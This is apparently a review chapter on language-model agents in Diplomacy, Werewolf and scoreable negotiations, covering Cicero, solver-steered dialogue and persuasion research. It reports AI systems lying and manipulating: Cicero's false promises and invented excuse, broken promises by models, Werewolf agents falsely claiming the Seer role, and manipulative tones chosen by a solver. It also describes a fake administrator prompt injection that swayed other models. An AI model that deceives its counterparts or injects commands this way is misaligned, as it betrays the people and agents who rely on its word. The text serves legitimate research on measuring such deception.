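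Cicero then chooses its own orders by maximising u_i(a_i, π_−i) + λ log τ_i(a_i), this time with λ = 0.003. The last term weakly favours orders that fit what Cicero has said. If the conversation makes a betrayal 100 times less likely than keeping the promise, this term lowers the betrayal's relative score by 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. A win is worth 1 on this scale, so Cicero prefers the betrayal if it raises u_i by more than 0.014. Cicero's messages therefore affect its predictions of other players more than its own choice of orders.

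The chosen orders become part of an intent, a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. For the current turn, Cicero's half contains the orders it actually plans to give. For the partner's half, Cicero selects the action that is best for itself from those the partner is reasonably likely to take. It recomputes the intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits its own orders from the latest version.

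A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the intent into English. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the partner's help, it might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?" To train this model, the researchers labelled human messages with intents. Because senders might have lied or changed plans, they didn't simply use the orders that followed, but had another model, trained only on seemingly truthful conversations, estimate which orders each message implied. Experts checked messages in 126 game situations and found that 93 per cent of those written from an intent fitted the plan, compared with 83 per cent of those written without one.

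Several filters then reject bad messages. A set of 16 classifiers caught 83 per cent of nonsense messages in a test, and a second filter caught 65 per cent of messages that contradicted the intent. The value filter estimates how everyone would play after reading a message and blocks it if Cicero's planned orders would then do worse. Without this filter, Cicero might tell a neighbour which province it was about to attack.

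Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero estimates an 85 per cent chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England accepts but also asks the French armies to leave two provinces, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

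### The 2022 league

Cicero played 40 games between August and October 2022 in a league with five-minute negotiation turns. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. An even split among seven players would give each 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

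The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told opponents which games included an AI. One player voiced suspicion after a game, but none did during play. The short turns probably helped Cicero go undetected, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, because people in a hurry make odd mistakes too. The result also can't show whether Cicero won by talking or moving its units well.

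### Honest when sent?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", though they concede that some messages contradicted its plans. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examine the game transcripts and call Cicero "an expert liar".

In the main example, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing Austria in another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. After a ten-minute technical failure,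 a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design may answer some of these charges, because it recomputes its plan after every message and so can make a promise that fits its current plan, then act differently later. That could explain the demilitarized zone case. Park and colleagues argue that it can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after planning the attack with Germany.

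Their argument is sound, but the false promise may not have come from a plan to deceive. The planner chose only the current turn's orders in an intent. For later turns, Cicero used a model that imitates people. So a promise about what it would do if somebody invaded may have had no plan behind it. This would make little difference to England, and Park and colleagues would still call it deception, which they define as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own. Their selected examples can't establish how often this happened.

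In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the Cicero team, describes what happened when Cicero had decided to act against a player. Its candidate messages revealed this, and the value filter rejected them all, so Cicero went silent. The next turn, it often apologized, saying it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it picked up this excuse from human players, who often say something similar after a silence. Many people accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero.

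Cicero withheld information by staying silent and misrepresented the truth with its excuse. Dharna and colleagues say Cicero learned to exploit this, but that may overstate what training taught it. Reinforcement learning shaped Cicero's estimates of positions and moves, while the model that wrote the messages learned by imitation. A filter that blocked truthful messages that would hurt Cicero's position and a model that supplied the usual human excuse were enough to produce the pattern.

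### Comparing words with plans and orders

To settle such disputes with numbers, a researcher needs the message, the player's plan when they wrote it, and their final orders. A message that contradicts the plan was false when the player sent it. If the message matches the plan but not the orders, the player changed the plan later, and may or may not have owed the partner a warning. A researcher who has only the messages and orders can't tell these two cases apart.

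Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied 24 games between Cicero and people. They asked the human players to enter their intended orders before each round of talk and logged Cicero's intents. A program translated the messages into moves. It counted a broken commitment when a player said they would make a move and then didn't order it, and a successful persuasion when a player adopted a suggested move that hadn't been in their original plan.

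| Sender and receiver | Broken commitments, per message | Successful persuasion, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this count Cicero broke its word less often than people did, but the human players marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of each other's. However, they were poor judges of lying. Receivers spotted only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other.

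The commitment figures are less reliable than they look. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51 per cent of the broken commitments the program detected were real, and it missed 29 per cent of the real ones. The comparison rests on 53 cases from Cicero and 98 from people, so a modest difference in the program's accuracy between the two groups could change the result. The program also checks only commitments to specific moves. When a person playing Italy welcomed an alliance with Turkey and then betrayed it, the program found nothing to check, because neither player had named a move. It counts honest changes of plan and mistyped orders as broken commitments. It does not count attacks by players who said nothing beforehand, which makes Cicero look better than it should if Zijlstra's account is right.

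The same research group later tried to warn players before the orders came in. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) compares a proposal with the actions that Cicero predicts. If they differ, the proposal may be deceptive. The warning can come early enough to be useful, but it depends on how well Cicero forecasts human play.

### How much did the talk contribute?

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, so Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the effect of its conversation separately. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could communicate. Depending on the game, those three used ordinary English, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games.

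Messages about moves were the most useful form of communication. They added an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, but the uncertainty ranged from −0.5 to 0.9, so talk may have made no difference. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres, about 14 times as much.

This is good evidence that Cicero is a strong tactician, but weaker evidence about its conversations with people. Copies of Cicero share the same habits and can predict each other fairly well without talking, so they may have little to tell each other. A direct test would have a silent Cicero play against humans who can talk. Still, the persuasion rates also suggest that Cicero is better at tactics than at talk, since people followed 10.9 per cent of its suggestions and 21.1 per cent of each other's. But the players in this study knew that bots were taking part and became good at recognizing them,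 which may have made them less willing to listen.

### General models at the same board

Cicero needed tens of thousands of human games and several specialised networks, but by 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full game from a written description. In a project called AI Diplomacy, 18 models played each other. The launch post, Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, reported impressions from watching the games. It described OpenAI's o3 as a "master manipulator" and said that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when losing.

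*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, measures how language models play Diplomacy without being trained on it. The software describes the board to a model in text, including nearby enemies, reachable supply centres and all legal orders. The model also keeps a private diary and rates every other power from enemy to ally. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Each turn had three rounds of messages, and games could run no later than the game year 1925.

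A player's score is the number of years survived plus the number of centres held, with a bonus for winning early. A France that survives all 25 years and ends with 16 centres scores 41.

| Model playing France | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
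| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, but the top six are too close to rank. All of them date from mid-2025 or earlier. They faced weak opponents and no human players, so their scores can't be compared with Cicero's. The instructions also mattered. When Duffy and colleagues forcefully told Devstral-Small to attack instead of holding its ground, its wins as France rose from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10.

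o3 seems to have done worse when players could talk. It beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, a lead that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

They also tracked the promises four of the models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another judged whether the next orders kept them. The table gives the share of promises each model broke.

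| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 per cent. The rate in the Cicero games was much lower, at 1 or 2 per cent, but it was a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise.

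Duffy and colleagues think the pattern shows that models understand strategic costs and break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Much of it could instead come from the models' difficulty writing orders. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and under the first prompts 59 per cent of Mistral Small's orders left its units in place. To keep a promise of support, a model must write a correct support order, which these models often failed to do. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. They were also only moderately consistent, agreeing on 84 per cent of a sample of 50 messages, and all three judges in that check were GPT-4o at different settings. The four models did not include o3 or Claude 4 Opus, so this analysis did not test the most striking claims from the launch.

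In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues had a model play Turkey, which every other power considered an enemy, and told it which method of persuasion to use. Mistral Small played the other six powers. Lies and sincere apologies improved their attitudes toward Turkey more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness did. Lies worked 11 per cent of the time. A prompt injection disguised as an administrator's command worked 31 per cent of the time and shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best ordinary method.

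Researchers can separate broken promises from blunders by making the model write down its plan first. *When Agents Lie* (2026) does this in six standard games that are much simpler than Diplomacy. Three leading models each stated a private intention, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 per cent of the departures from an announcement were already in the private plan, so a later change of plan can't explain them. For the same model, the rate ranged from 0 to 98.6 per cent depending on the game. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as non-binding. When the two kinds played each other, a gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and was still there after ten.

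## Dialogue as a game that an equilibrium solver can work on

Cicero's planner searched a finite list of legal orders, and its messages followed from the resulting plan. A debate or a negotiation over fruit has no such list, so someone must write one before a planner can search it. Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind wrote one for ordinary conversation in *States as Strings as Strategies*, later retitled *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*. A solver, a program that computes equilibria, chooses an instruction, and the language model then writes the message under that instruction.

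### The conversation as a tree

Game theorists draw a turn-based game as a tree. Each branch is a possible move, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete game. In a small poker game, the first move is a random deal of the cards, the players then bet or pass, and each tip records who wins how many chips. Gemp and colleagues match each part of such a tree to part of a conversation.

| In the game tree | In the conversation |
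|---|---|
| State | The text so far, with the player's private information and own past moves |
| Move | An instruction in the prompt, such as "use a calm tone", and a choice of recipient |
| Chance | The random seed with which the model picks its words |
| End | A limit on messages, or a model's judgement that the talk is over |
| Payoff | A number that a model works out from the finished conversation |

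The seed is the number that starts a computer's random choices. Given the same text, instruction and seed, the model always writes the same message, so its sampling can be treated as a random draw from a few outcomes. A player doesn't see the other side's instructions but may guess from a curt reply that they asked for an assertive tone, much as a poker player guesses at a hand from a bet.

Gemp and colleagues decided against using the sentence itself as the move because the solver would then have to find the best string of words at every state, and the model's ability to write would go unused. They also decided against adjusting the model's weights. An equilibrium may not exist when the strategies form a continuous range of weights, and a person can't tell what a strategy is by looking at the weights.

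Even a short menu produces a large tree. With four tones and two seeds, each message has eight possible versions, so a conversation of four messages has 8^4 = 4,096 possible endings. To fill in the whole tree, the model must write 4,680 messages and score all 4,096 conversations.

### Why a speaker should mix two tones

Suppose two people debate. The first speaker can be calm or forceful, and her opponent can be friendly or stern. The table gives the first speaker's chance of winning.

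| | Opponent is friendly | Opponent is stern |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is calm | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Speaker is forceful | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If she is always calm, an opponent who knows this will always be stern, which holds her chance of winning to 0.3. He can hold it to 0.4 by being friendly if she is always forceful. If she is instead calm with probability p, her chance of winning is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p against a friendly opponent and 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p against a stern one. The two are equal at p = 0.5, where she wins half the time whatever he does. By the same reasoning, he should be friendly two-thirds of the time.

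Exploitability is how much an opponent could gain by knowing a player's strategy. Measured from the equilibrium value of 0.5, it is 0.2 for a speaker who is always calm and zero for one who uses the equal mix. Gemp and colleagues use a related measure, NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by changing strategy alone and is 0 at an equilibrium. If the speaker is always calm and the opponent always friendly, she can't improve on her 0.6 chance, but he can raise his from 0.4 to 0.7 by turning stern, so NashConv is 0.3.

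### One update of regret minimisation

A little algebra solves the two-by-two debate. For larger trees, Gemp and colleagues use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method best known from poker. After each round of simulated play, the program works out how much better each move would have done than the strategy in use. The running total of these differences is the move's regret:

R_t(a) = R_{t−1}(a) + u(a, σ_t) − u(σ_t)

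Here u(σ_t) is the player's expected payoff when both sides follow their round-t strategies, and u(a, σ_t) is the expected payoff if the player had chosen a while the other side kept its round-t strategy. In the next round, the player chooses each move that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret, and the other moves get probability zero. If no move has positive regret, the player chooses among all moves with equal probability.

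Both debaters start by choosing calm or forceful with equal probability. Against this mix, a speaker would win with probability 0.45 if she were always calm and 0.55 if she were always forceful, compared with 0.50 for her own mix. Her regrets are −0.05 for calm and 0.05 for forceful, so in round 2 she is always forceful.

| Round | Speaker calm | Opponent friendly | Her regret for calm afterwards | Her regret for forceful afterwards |
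|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 0.15 | −0.05 |

In round 2, the opponent meets only forcefulness and would have done better by being friendly, so he switches. That makes calm attractive to her again. The players keep switching in response to each other, but the averages of their strategies over many rounds approach the equilibrium.

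In a longer conversation, the program keeps separate regrets for every state. It weights each state's regrets by how likely chance and the other player were to lead there, assuming the player herself was trying to reach it. That assumption is why the regrets are called "counterfactual". For example, if the other side almost never insults anyone, the regrets about how to answer an insult get little weight.

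The averages reliably reach an equilibrium only when two players have directly opposed interests. In bargaining, where both players can gain, the averages approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play where neither side would gain by abandoning it for one fixed strategy chosen in advance. This condition is weaker because the pattern can include moves that a player would want to change when the time comes to make them.

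### How the menu grows

Regret minimisation can only weigh instructions already on its list. To lengthen the list, Gemp and colleagues adapted policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that solves a small game, adds each player's best response to the solution and solves the enlarged game.

In the debate, suppose the speaker starts with only the calm tone and the opponent with only the friendly one. The opponent's best reply to calm is stern, so the program adds stern to his list. In the enlarged game he is always stern and she wins 0.3. Her best reply to stern is forceful, which wins 0.7, and adding it to her list gives the equilibrium worked out above. Suppose the search then finds a joking tone that wins 0.7 against friendly and 0.2 against stern. Against his equilibrium mix of two-thirds friendly and one-third stern, joking wins about 0.53, which is more than her current 0.5, so the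 program adds it. In the new equilibrium she jokes 37.5 per cent of the time, is forceful the rest, and never uses the calm tone.

PSRO normally finds a best reply by training a network, which is slow. Gemp and colleagues get candidates from the language model instead. In the version they tested, the model proposes a batch of new instructions, and the program plays each against the current mix and picks the highest scorer. They also sketch more sophisticated searches. One shows the model the existing instructions in order from worst to best and has it continue the series. Another has it invent new categories, such as diction or voice alongside tone, with options for each. The loop stops when the search finds nothing new for either player, though better instructions may still exist.

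### Meetings, fruit and debates

All the experiments used PaLM 2 S, a Google model of 2023. It wrote both sides' messages and also scored the results.

| Domain | Private information | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | Free days and the value of each day | The day to propose, or a tone | Value of the agreed day, 0 without agreement |
| Trading fruit | A basket and the value of each fruit | A tone | Change in the value of the basket |
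| Debate | None | An appeal to logic, character or emotion | 0 to 1 |

In one fruit game, Bob values a banana at 5 and a kiwi at 3, so giving up one banana for two kiwis earns him 1 point. The control was the instruction "any", which represents a model without guidance by leaving the choice to the model. The next table gives averages over many generated games. The gain is what one player gets by switching from "any" to the CFR strategy while the others keep playing "any".

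| | Games | Score range | Gain over "any" | NashConv of the CFR strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 328 | 0 to 1 | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Meetings, with days as moves | 67 | 0 to 20 | 1.596 | 0.417 |

The gains come to about 11 per cent of the range in debates and 8 per cent in meetings, and the remaining incentive to deviate is about 2 per cent in each. These are respectable results for a solver not designed for conversation. But the gains are against opponents without guidance, and since Gemp and colleagues give no NashConv for "any", we can't tell how much less exploitable the solver made the model. The comparison also favours the solver because it had already simulated the game it then played. A fairer control would have tried each fixed instruction in advance and kept the best.

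A further check tested whether the instructions visibly affected the messages. The model classified each debate message by which of the three appeals had produced it. It was right 59 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent when the prompts defined the terms, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. It nearly always recognised logic (98 per cent with definitions) but did worse with emotion (61) and character (56). Gemp and colleagues point out that people's intentions are often unclear from their messages too, and the theory allows for that. Still, if two instructions produce much the same text, any difference in their scores is mostly noise, and the solver will favour one instruction because of it.

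The response oracles started from four tones: "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any". In the runs that Gemp and colleagues show, "submissive" was at first the most likely tone at equilibrium in both the meeting and fruit-trading games. They suggest that a submissive message may work like "puppy dog eyes" on a model trained on many human appeals to fairness. If so, the solver would have found a form of manipulation, because the tone sways the partner without a better offer.

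As the menu of tones grew, the fruit traders shifted towards assertive, angry and enthusiastic ones. Gemp and colleagues compared this with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of both players' gains over having no deal. The main tone in that solution was calm. The two sides might do better jointly by staying calm, but because each does better individually by pushing harder, an equilibrium solver selects the more forceful tones unless someone gives it a different objective.

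### A policy for games nobody has solved

Solving a new tree before every conversation would take far too much computation, so Gemp and colleagues had the language model generate 200 games by varying the names, baskets, values and opening messages of a few examples. They ran ten rounds of CFR on each game and saved the solver's recommended mix of tones at every state. They then converted the text of each state into a list of 768 numbers and trained a small network to predict the mix from it. In a new game, the network takes the conversation so far and returns a probability for each tone. The software draws a tone from these probabilities and adds it to the prompt, and PaLM 2, which is not retrained, writes the message.

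To test the network on unseen games, Gemp and colleagues let a player choose between it and the plain model, and computed the equilibrium of that choice. In the meeting games, the equilibrium put more weight on the network, and they conclude that the network earns more. That doesn't quite follow, because in a mixed equilibrium every option in use earns the same against the other side's mix. In the debate, for example, the opponent is friendly twice as often as he is stern, yet he wins exactly half the time with either tone. The average score of each policy against a common set of opponents would have been easier to interpret.

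*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) builds a much larger table of the same kind, with 13 language models as the possible moves. It fills in the payoffs from recorded bargaining games and solves for the equilibrium.

### Sentences that are not on the menu

An equilibrium over four tones protects a speaker only against an opponent who uses those tones. Suppose the opponent in the debate can also quote a damning statistic, which leaves the speaker with a 0.2 chance of winning whether she is calm or forceful. Her equal mix of the two then loses four times in five, but its exploitability in the solver's table is still zero because the table doesn't include the statistic.

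Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* and try to answer it. In Werewolf, two of seven players are secretly werewolves who eliminate the others at night, and by day everyone argues about whom to vote out. One villager, the Seer, can check another player's role each night. The researchers let a small model, Llama 3 8B, talk freely through many games, and software sorted its statements into clusters by meaning. Each cluster became one move, CFR solved the resulting game, and further training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of statement that the solution favoured. The researchers repeated this process for three iterations, using the retrained model's games to form new clusters.

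| Agent, against the final version | Wins as werewolves | Wins as villagers |
|---|---|---|
| First iteration | 54% | 18% |
| Second iteration | 63% | 23% |
| Third iteration | 73% | 27% |
| Fixed list of 13 moves | 66% | 21% |

The improvement over the iterations supports the idea that moves taken from the model's own speech can get better with training. The lead over the fixed list is weaker evidence, because the final agent's margins of error are 11 points either way. In the first iteration's clusters, some werewolves gave themselves away. Werewolves in later iterations claimed to be the Seer and announced invented findings, a form of misrepresentation that developed because Werewolf rewards it.

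The menu can be too rigid as well as too short, because a player in the response-oracle version keeps the same instruction for the whole conversation. The player can't, for example, be candid only until the partner trusts it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) remove this limit in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* by searching for a small program that reads the conversation so far and writes the next instruction. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), the language model writes each best response as executable code instead of a prompt.

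Another option is to have no fixed menu of strategies. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), the model writes a new list of five strategies at every turn of a repeated negotiation and picks the one it judges best given past dealings with the opponent. This allows a wider range of strategies, but a list that changes every turn doesn't give a solver a stable game, so the choice again depends on the model's judgement. *Game of Thought* (2026) instead narrows the conversation to questions with yes-or-no answers. Within that limit, it uses game theory to choose questions and improves on earlier methods in the worst case.

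Whatever form the moves take, the solver's result is specific to the language model used. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) makes this explicit in a theoretical framework where players choose prompts and an equilibrium must include both the prompts and the actions the model derives from them. If a newer model responds differently to "be assertive", the payoffs change and someone has to solve the game again.

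### Solving for persuasion

Li and colleagues apply the method to Bayesian persuasion, where one side, the sender, only aims to influence the other, the receiver. Unlike in cheap talk, the sender commits to a rule for what to reveal, and the receiver knows the rule.

The main example is a professor who writes recommendation letters. Of 90 students, 30 are strong and 60 are weak. A company gains 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 for every student hired. If he recommends only the strong students, the company hires 30. If he recommends everybody, the letters carry no information and the company hires nobody. His best rule is to recommend all the strong students and just under half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then slightly more likely to be strong than weak, so the company hires everyone he recommends, almost 60 students.

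Li and colleagues report that their solver reproduces known solutions of this kind, and they prove that it converges to an approximate equilibrium. But they found that models trained as assistants had trouble writing letters that hide or blur the truth. To speed up the search, they added another model that rates how much a draft conceals and feeds the rating back for revision. Because this feedback helped the solver produce evasive letters, the letters are poor evidence that a language model would discover the tactic from the payoffs alone.

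### What the scorer gets wrong, the solver learns

Gemp and colleagues noticed that their scoring model sometimes recorded a trade when the last message was only a counter-offer. Suppose that with one tone, three in ten conversations end with an unanswered counter-offer worth 8 points to its sender. If the scorer counts these as deals, the tone earns 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points per conversation for trades that never happened. The solver then recommends that tone, and NashConv doesn't reveal the error because it measures deviations with the same faulty score.

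The remedy in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) is to have agents enter their offers as structured actions, separate from the conversation. It would also suit negotiations over meetings and fruit, where a deal is a matter of fact. It wouldn't help with debate, where the score is the judge's opinion. If PaLM 2 learns a strategy by debating itself, with PaLM 2 as the judge, the strategy may score well simply because it fits PaLM 2's preferences.

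### Opponents who don't play their part

An equilibrium strategy is also cautious. Against an opponent who is always friendly, the speaker in the debate would win 0.6 by staying calm, but her equal mix wins only 0.5. Her caution gives up possible winnings whenever the other side plays badly, as language models still often do. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) finds that frontier models still have strong anchoring biases in negotiation games, meaning that a number or phrase mentioned early shifts the outcome towards it. Greater general ability had not led them to play equilibrium strategies. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce find much the same in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Their agents inferred early and accurately what the other side valued, but often made concessions without getting anything they valued in return, and the opening offers largely decided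 the final terms.

These failures are a reason to keep strategy in a separate solver, but also to doubt a solver that assumes rational opponents. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a competition agent in which classical solvers compute the offers and a language model writes the messages around them. The solvers were fairly easy to build, and most of the difficulty came from opponents who didn't behave as the solvers assumed. The agent also has a menu for wording, with a scale from evidence to intuition and five kinds of moral appeal. It tries the appeals out, favors those that work, and remembers them for the next meeting with the same opponent, rather than solving for an equilibrium over the menu.

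## A six-party negotiation with greedy and sabotaging players

Diplomacy players negotiate in pairs and can still move their armies if the talks fail. But many real decisions require most of the people affected to accept one package, so each person has some power to hold it up. Negotiation teachers have students practise this with scoreable games, which are role-plays where each party has a secret score sheet that assigns points to every possible term. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had language models play such a game in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, first released as *LLM-Deliberation*. At first every party was willing to compromise, and later the researchers told one to be greedy or to wreck the deal.

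### Six score sheets and one deal

A company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the Ministry of Culture and Sport, the city's governor, the local workers' union, neighbouring cities that fear losing tourists, and an environmental group called the Green Alliance. The six parties must agree on the government grant (four options), the location (three), the environmental impact (three), the compensation for neighbouring cities (five) and the hiring of union members (four). A deal consists of one option for each issue, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 720 possible deals.

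Each party scores a deal by adding up its points for the chosen options, to a maximum of 100, and should refuse any deal that scores below its own minimum. A deal passes if at least five parties, including Eventix and the Ministry, reach their minimums. Eventix and the Ministry both have a veto. Abdelnabi and colleagues count about 55 deals that pass and 12 that satisfy all six parties. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, found a bug in the count and put the number of passing deals at 77.

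Because the parties value the issues differently, two of them can both gain by trading concessions. Suppose the current proposal has a grant of £1 billion and compensation of £100 million. If the grant rises to £1.5 billion, Eventix gains 9 points and the neighbouring cities lose 5, because the cities want the Ministry to save money for their own projects. If the compensation rises to £200 million, Eventix loses 5 points and the cities gain 15. With both changes, Eventix gains 4 points and the cities gain 10.

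The table gives total scores for this trade and for a larger one. The other terms stay the same: a mostly onshore site with a few offshore buildings, protection for local seals and whales, and one union worker for every non-union worker.

| Grant and compensation | Eventix (minimum 55) | Cities (minimum 31) | Ministry (minimum 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion, £100 million | 60 | 38 | 87 |
| £1.5 billion, £200 million | 64 | 48 | 76 |
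| £2 billion, £300 million | 65 | 55 | 53 |

Eventix and the cities would both prefer the third deal, but the Ministry, which pays the grant, would veto it. The Green Alliance gets 47 points from each of the three deals and needs 50. Moving the second deal entirely onshore raises the alliance's score to 70 and keeps Eventix, the cities and the Ministry above their minimums, though Eventix has only 1 point to spare.

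### One turn at the table

Eventix opens by proposing its preferred deal. The six parties then take 24 turns in total, in random order. At each turn, the model receives the project description, the rules, its own score sheet and minimum, and the last six public messages. It also sees the private plan it wrote on its previous turn.

The prompt has the model reason privately in steps. The model calculates what earlier proposals are worth to it, infers what the other parties prefer, drafts three deals above its own minimum and selects one. It then writes a short public message proposing that deal, which must not reveal any scores. Finally, it writes a secret plan for its next turn.

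After the last turn, Eventix proposes the final deal. The prompts mention a vote, but as García and colleagues point out, nobody casts one. The software counts a party as agreeing if the deal meets that party's minimum score. The other five parties can therefore influence the result only through what they say to Eventix beforehand. If the deal fails, each party gets its minimum score.

### Results from the first models

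Abdelnabi and colleagues ran about 20 games per model. In each game, the same model played all six parties, which were told to compromise. In the table, "below minimum" is the share of proposals worth less to the proposer than its minimum. "Leaks" is the share of public messages that GPT-4 judged to contain secret scores or minimums.

| Model | Final deal passes | All six satisfied | Below minimum | Leaks |
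|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 33% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 17% | 11% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 21% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro | 45% | 0% | 13% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 8% | 19% | 25% |

Arithmetic errors explain much of GPT-3.5's failure. If Eventix miscounts its points and proposes a deal below its minimum, the deal fails for the whole group. When GPT-3.5 played only Eventix and GPT-4 played everyone else, half the games succeeded.

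GPT-4 also did worse when there were fewer acceptable deals. When Abdelnabi and colleagues raised the parties' minimums until only 17 deals passed, GPT-4's success rate fell to 30 per cent. With three parties instead of six, it satisfied everyone in 90 per cent of games.

Removing reasoning steps had surprisingly uneven effects.

| Reasoning steps in GPT-4's prompt | Final deal passes |
|---|---|
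| None | 25% |
| All | 15% |
| All except drafting three deals | 45% |
| All except drafting and planning | 28% |
| All except drafting and valuing earlier proposals | 81% |
| Only selecting a deal and planning | 60% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues found that when GPT-4 drafted and compared several deals, it tended to choose those that gave its own party more points. By contrast, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 20 per cent of games when the prompt included all the steps, and in none without the planning step or the step of inferring others' preferences. The researchers tested Gemini and the open models with the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4, so the comparison probably favours GPT-4.

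### What the reproductions found

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, conclude that the test doesn't support an objective ranking of models, because their performance varies between games and prompts. In García's figures, for example, GPT-4o mini beat Qwen 2.5 32B in the Aberdeen game by 80 per cent to 60, but did worse in two of the three other games, with 0 per cent to Qwen's 10 in one and 10 per cent to Qwen's 20 in the other. Each result is based on ten plays of a game, so the last two differences are a single play each.

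Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found two faults in the scoring code that could inflate success rates. The code lowered Eventix's minimum by 10 points in every game, though under the rules in the prompt, a 10-point bonus applied only if agreement was unanimous. And if Eventix's final message contained no readable deal, the code used Eventix's last readable deal instead.

Most of the leaks in García and colleagues' own runs came from formatting errors. If a model left out the tags around its public answer, the software published the model's private reasoning too. They found this kind of error in 46 per cent of answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and in none from the larger Qwen 2.5 32B. A high leak rate may therefore be a poor measure of whether a model can keep a secret while bargaining. Some of the original leaks were real, however. GPT-3.5 sometimes cited its own score when arguing publicly for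 a deal.

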